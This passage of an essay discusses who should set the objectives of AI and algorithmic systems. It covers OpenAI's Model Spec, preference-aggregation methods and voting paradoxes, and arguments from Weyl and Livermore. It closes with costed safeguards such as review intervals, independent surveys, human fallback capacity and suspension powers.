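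OpenAI published a revised Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which developers and users cannot override. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that people can change and that OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

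A user therefore has a good deal of control over her own assistant, but she and other citizens have no vote on the boundaries. The Spec warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", and a similar objection applies to a company that decides which boundaries everyone must accept. Some boundaries, such as a refusal to help make weapons, should not be up to individual users, but a legislature could set them.

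Public consultation has changed what a real system optimises at least once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how American patients, doctors and advocates debated the algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant. The old algorithm used time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient would probably gain, and people objected that it was unfair to older patients. The process took 20 years and produced an algorithm that uses ten variables.

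| Method | What people submit | How it is combined | Who edits it | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Short statements and votes | Agreement multiplied across groups | Researchers | Nothing |
| Habermas Machine | Paragraphs, rankings and criticisms | Predicted rankings, then real ones | A language model | Nothing |
| Model Spec | Comments | OpenAI decides | OpenAI | Nothing |
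| Kidney allocation | Arguments in public consultations | Several rounds of feedback | Officials and experts | The new algorithm became the rule |

### Three objections to combining opinions

Each of the first two methods looks for the statement with the highest score, so combining people's preferences is itself a form of optimisation, and somebody has to choose the score. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters. Suppose they are choosing an objective for the school program:

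| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Family preference | Short journeys | Social mix |
| 2 | Short journeys | Social mix | Family preference |
| 1 | Social mix | Short journeys | Family preference |

If only first choices count, family preference wins with four. But if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, short journeys wins by nine points to eight, even though a majority put family preference first. Methods that look for agreement between groups can even favour a statement that most people in each group do not support. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement supported by 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans with one supported by 30 and 35 per cent respectively. The platform Remesh would favour the second, because its lowest support in either party is higher. Multiplying the two levels of support, as Anthropic's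 project does, would also rank it higher (0.105 against 0.08).

No way of counting is neutral, then, but that does not mean experts might as well choose. Citizens can agree on a voting rule before they know whom it will favour, and they can check the count. They can also use the same rule for many decisions, so those who lose on schools may win on housing.

A second objection is that majorities can be wrong or unjust. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that Anthropic's process involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying agreement across groups was meant to prevent majorities from overriding minorities, but it protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 3 per cent of each of two groups, and everyone else supports a principle that harms them. The principle would score 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94, close to the highest score in the actual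 data, 0.96. Innerarity believes that democratic legitimacy comes from citizens' power to decide, however well or badly they use it. That is hard to accept for the wheelchair users, who also need rights that a majority cannot vote away and courts to enforce them.

The third objection is that a developer or ministry may consult people only to get them to accept what it has already decided. Revel and Pénigaud warn that politicians could use AI summaries of public opinion to justify decisions after making them. The test is whether a different answer from the public would have changed the decision. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council advised officials to stop Smart Check, but they ran the pilot anyway. An organisation can make this easier to judge by announcing before a consultation which results would make it change its plans.

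### Why an estimate does not replace a vote

In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen and works out from the answers who should govern the country. Revel and Pénigaud ask why a society with a good enough model of public opinion should still hold elections.

Accuracy is one difficulty. Suppose 52 per cent of citizens support a new objective, and a model predicts about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly. If it mistakes 20 per cent of supporters for opponents and 10 per cent of opponents for supporters, it will estimate support at

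0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.10 = 46.4 per cent,

and the wrong side will win. Better models would make such mistakes rarer, but most of Revel and Pénigaud's argument does not depend on them. They deny that there is a single collective will waiting for somebody to measure it. What people say they want depends on the options, on what they have heard, and even on whether they answer in secret. An election does not escape this, but its rules are simple enough for everyone to see that each person counts once. A language model weighs people's words in ways that neither they nor its developers can follow.

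Revel and Pénigaud also object that a language model cannot be held accountable for a decision. This is less persuasive, because a minister who relied on the model could be held accountable, as Albania's prime minister can be for Diella. Their worry about deference is more serious. If citizens believe that the model can identify what they want better than they can, nobody has the standing to say that it is wrong.

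A forecast that voters would approve a new objective cannot replace their vote. A woman's friends may correctly predict that she will accept a marriage proposal, but she is not engaged until she accepts. Similarly, even if the forecast is correct, voters have not approved the objective until they vote, and they can change their minds before then.

Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries to help people orient themselves while leaving the decisions to them. A summary might show the city that parents who complain about school places mostly object to the long journeys. The council could then add journey time to the options on the ballot.

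### Weyl's case against technocracy

Voting on objectives would not satisfy the economist Glen Weyl. *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should run most of government. A technocrat in this sense can accept that the public has the final say, provided it judges only the results and leaves the methods alone. A city that voted on its school program's objective every four years and left the rest to engineers would still be technocratic.

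Weyl argues that every formal system leaves out something important that its designers did not foresee. Designers also tend to come from the same narrow part of society, so they overlook problems that do not affect people like themselves. Members of the public may know what is missing, but experts let them contribute only through votes, "likes" and survey answers. Among themselves, experts write papers and argue in seminars, which suggests that they know how little a vote can express.

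If people can judge only results, they can object only after the damage is done. Weyl's worst example is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin's circle took grain that people needed to live, distrusted reports of shortage as nationalist propaganda, and punished those who sent them. Many historians think Stalin knew much more, and intended much more of the harm, than this account suggests. If they are right, the famine is better evidence of the danger of unchecked power than of the danger of faulty information.

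Weyl wants experts to make systems "legible", meaning simple enough for outsiders to understand, criticise and adapt. He concedes that his examples of legible design gave up significant functionality. Legibility can also conflict with "fidelity", or how much of the world a system takes into account. In the kidney algorithm, for example, ten variables reflect patients' situations better than two but are harder for a patient to follow.

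His evidence is mainly a list of disasters, from Brasília's empty avenues to the 2008 financial crisis. A fair test would also count the failures of systems that everybody understood. But the argument about missing information does not depend on disasters. Dantzig's missing limit on salt was information of this kind, and a conversation with his doctor was enough to supply it.

Weyl applies the same reasoning to AI. He compares the search for a safe and very powerful AI to a "genius dictator alignment problem", in which people try to make a brilliant dictator serve the public when it would be better to have no dictator. In his view, institutions that prevent anyone from holding so much power matter more than choosing the right values for the machine.

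### Livermore on officials who resist

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on friction even after the public has chosen. Officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons, and work slowly on orders they think wrong. Even an elected government should meet this resistance, because it gives others time to object to a hasty or tyrannical decision. Programs remove this safeguard because they carry out bad orders without delay.

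Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, only for algorithms that assist genuinely human institutions. He uses "algoarchy" for a state in which automation has removed the places where officials could resist. Putting a human in the loop is not enough to prevent this, because workers who sit alone approving decisions all day have nobody to argue with.

He accepts that automation may be worth the loss in some areas, including Albania's procurement. Even there, he says, officials who award contracts can bring new communities into politics and build alliances that challenge the government, and a program designed to stop favouritism might stop this too. But a losing bidder could reasonably call that favouritism too. His example of disability benefits is more convincing, because a caseworker can respond to circumstances that nobody thought to put on the form.

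Robodebt partly supports Livermore's argument. The compliance officers who used to read each file would probably have noticed many of the false debts. But other officials used their discretion to keep a legal warning from the cabinet, and Amsterdam's caseworkers used theirs in a biased way. Officials can also frustrate an objective that voters have legitimately chosen. The argument therefore better supports a right to refuse an order openly, with reasons, than a power to decide quietly.

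### Keeping the objective open

Safeguards that keep an objective open to change usually make a system perform somewhat worse by its current measure. To estimate how much worse, suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide 20,000 claims a year. A careful later review would find 80 per cent of the program's decisions correct, compared with 70 per cent if staff had decided the claims.

**Expiry dates.** The council could let the objective lapse after a fixed time unless it votes to renew it. Let c be the cost of a review, p the yearly chance that the objective stops serving its purpose, and h the harm this does each year until a review corrects it. If reviews take place every T years, such a fault will last T/2 years on average, so the yearly cost of reviews and faults together is roughly

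c/T + phT/2.

The combined yearly cost of reviews and expected harm is lowest when the time between reviews, in years, is T = √(2c/(ph)), where c is the cost of a review, p is the yearly chance of a fault, and h is the harm a fault does in a year. If a review costs €500,000, the yearly chance of a fault is one in ten, and a fault does €2.5 million of harm a year, the council should review the objective every two years, at a total cost of about €500,000 a year. Reviewing every five years would save money on reviews but raise the total to €725,000 a year. People will disagree about how to value the harm, so the interval is partly a political choice.

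Short terms also make suppliers less willing to invest. And an expiry date achieves little if legislators renew everything. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

**Independent statistics.** Councillors can review an objective properly only if they know what it leaves out. Lyotard wanted to open the data banks to the public, but an independent statistics office can also collect data they don't contain, for example by asking refused claimants how they are coping. A random sample of about 1,000 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within roughly three points, for a town or a whole country. At €50 an interview, an annual survey of that size would cost €50,000, which could otherwise be spent on deciding claims. The survey might damage the program's reputation, but it would not make the program's decisions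 worse.

Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check easily because it still had caseworkers. The benefits office could keep a working alternative to its program by giving staff a random 5 per cent of claims, so that they stay in practice. Overall accuracy would fall from 80 to 79.5 per cent, or about 100 more wrong decisions a year, and the office would have to pay the staff. In return it would have 1,000 human decisions a year to compare with the program's, enough to tell whether the program was still much better. Letting claimants choose a human would be fairer than a lottery, but it would spoil the comparison, because people who asked for one would probably have unusual cases.

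According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to support correction and shutdown. That helps the company, but a government that rents a model also needs the power to stop using it and a way to decide claims in the meantime. About 1,670 claims arrive each month, and staff who normally handle 5 per cent of them can decide only about 80. The office could prepare a crude rule for the rest, such as paying everyone who meets two basic conditions. If the rule is right 60 per cent of the time and runs for a month, accuracy for the year will fall to about 78 per cent.

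The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt at any time in the four years it ran, but the people with the power to stop it wanted the savings. It would be safer if an ombudsman or a court could also suspend a system, even though they would occasionally be too cautious and suspend one that was working properly.
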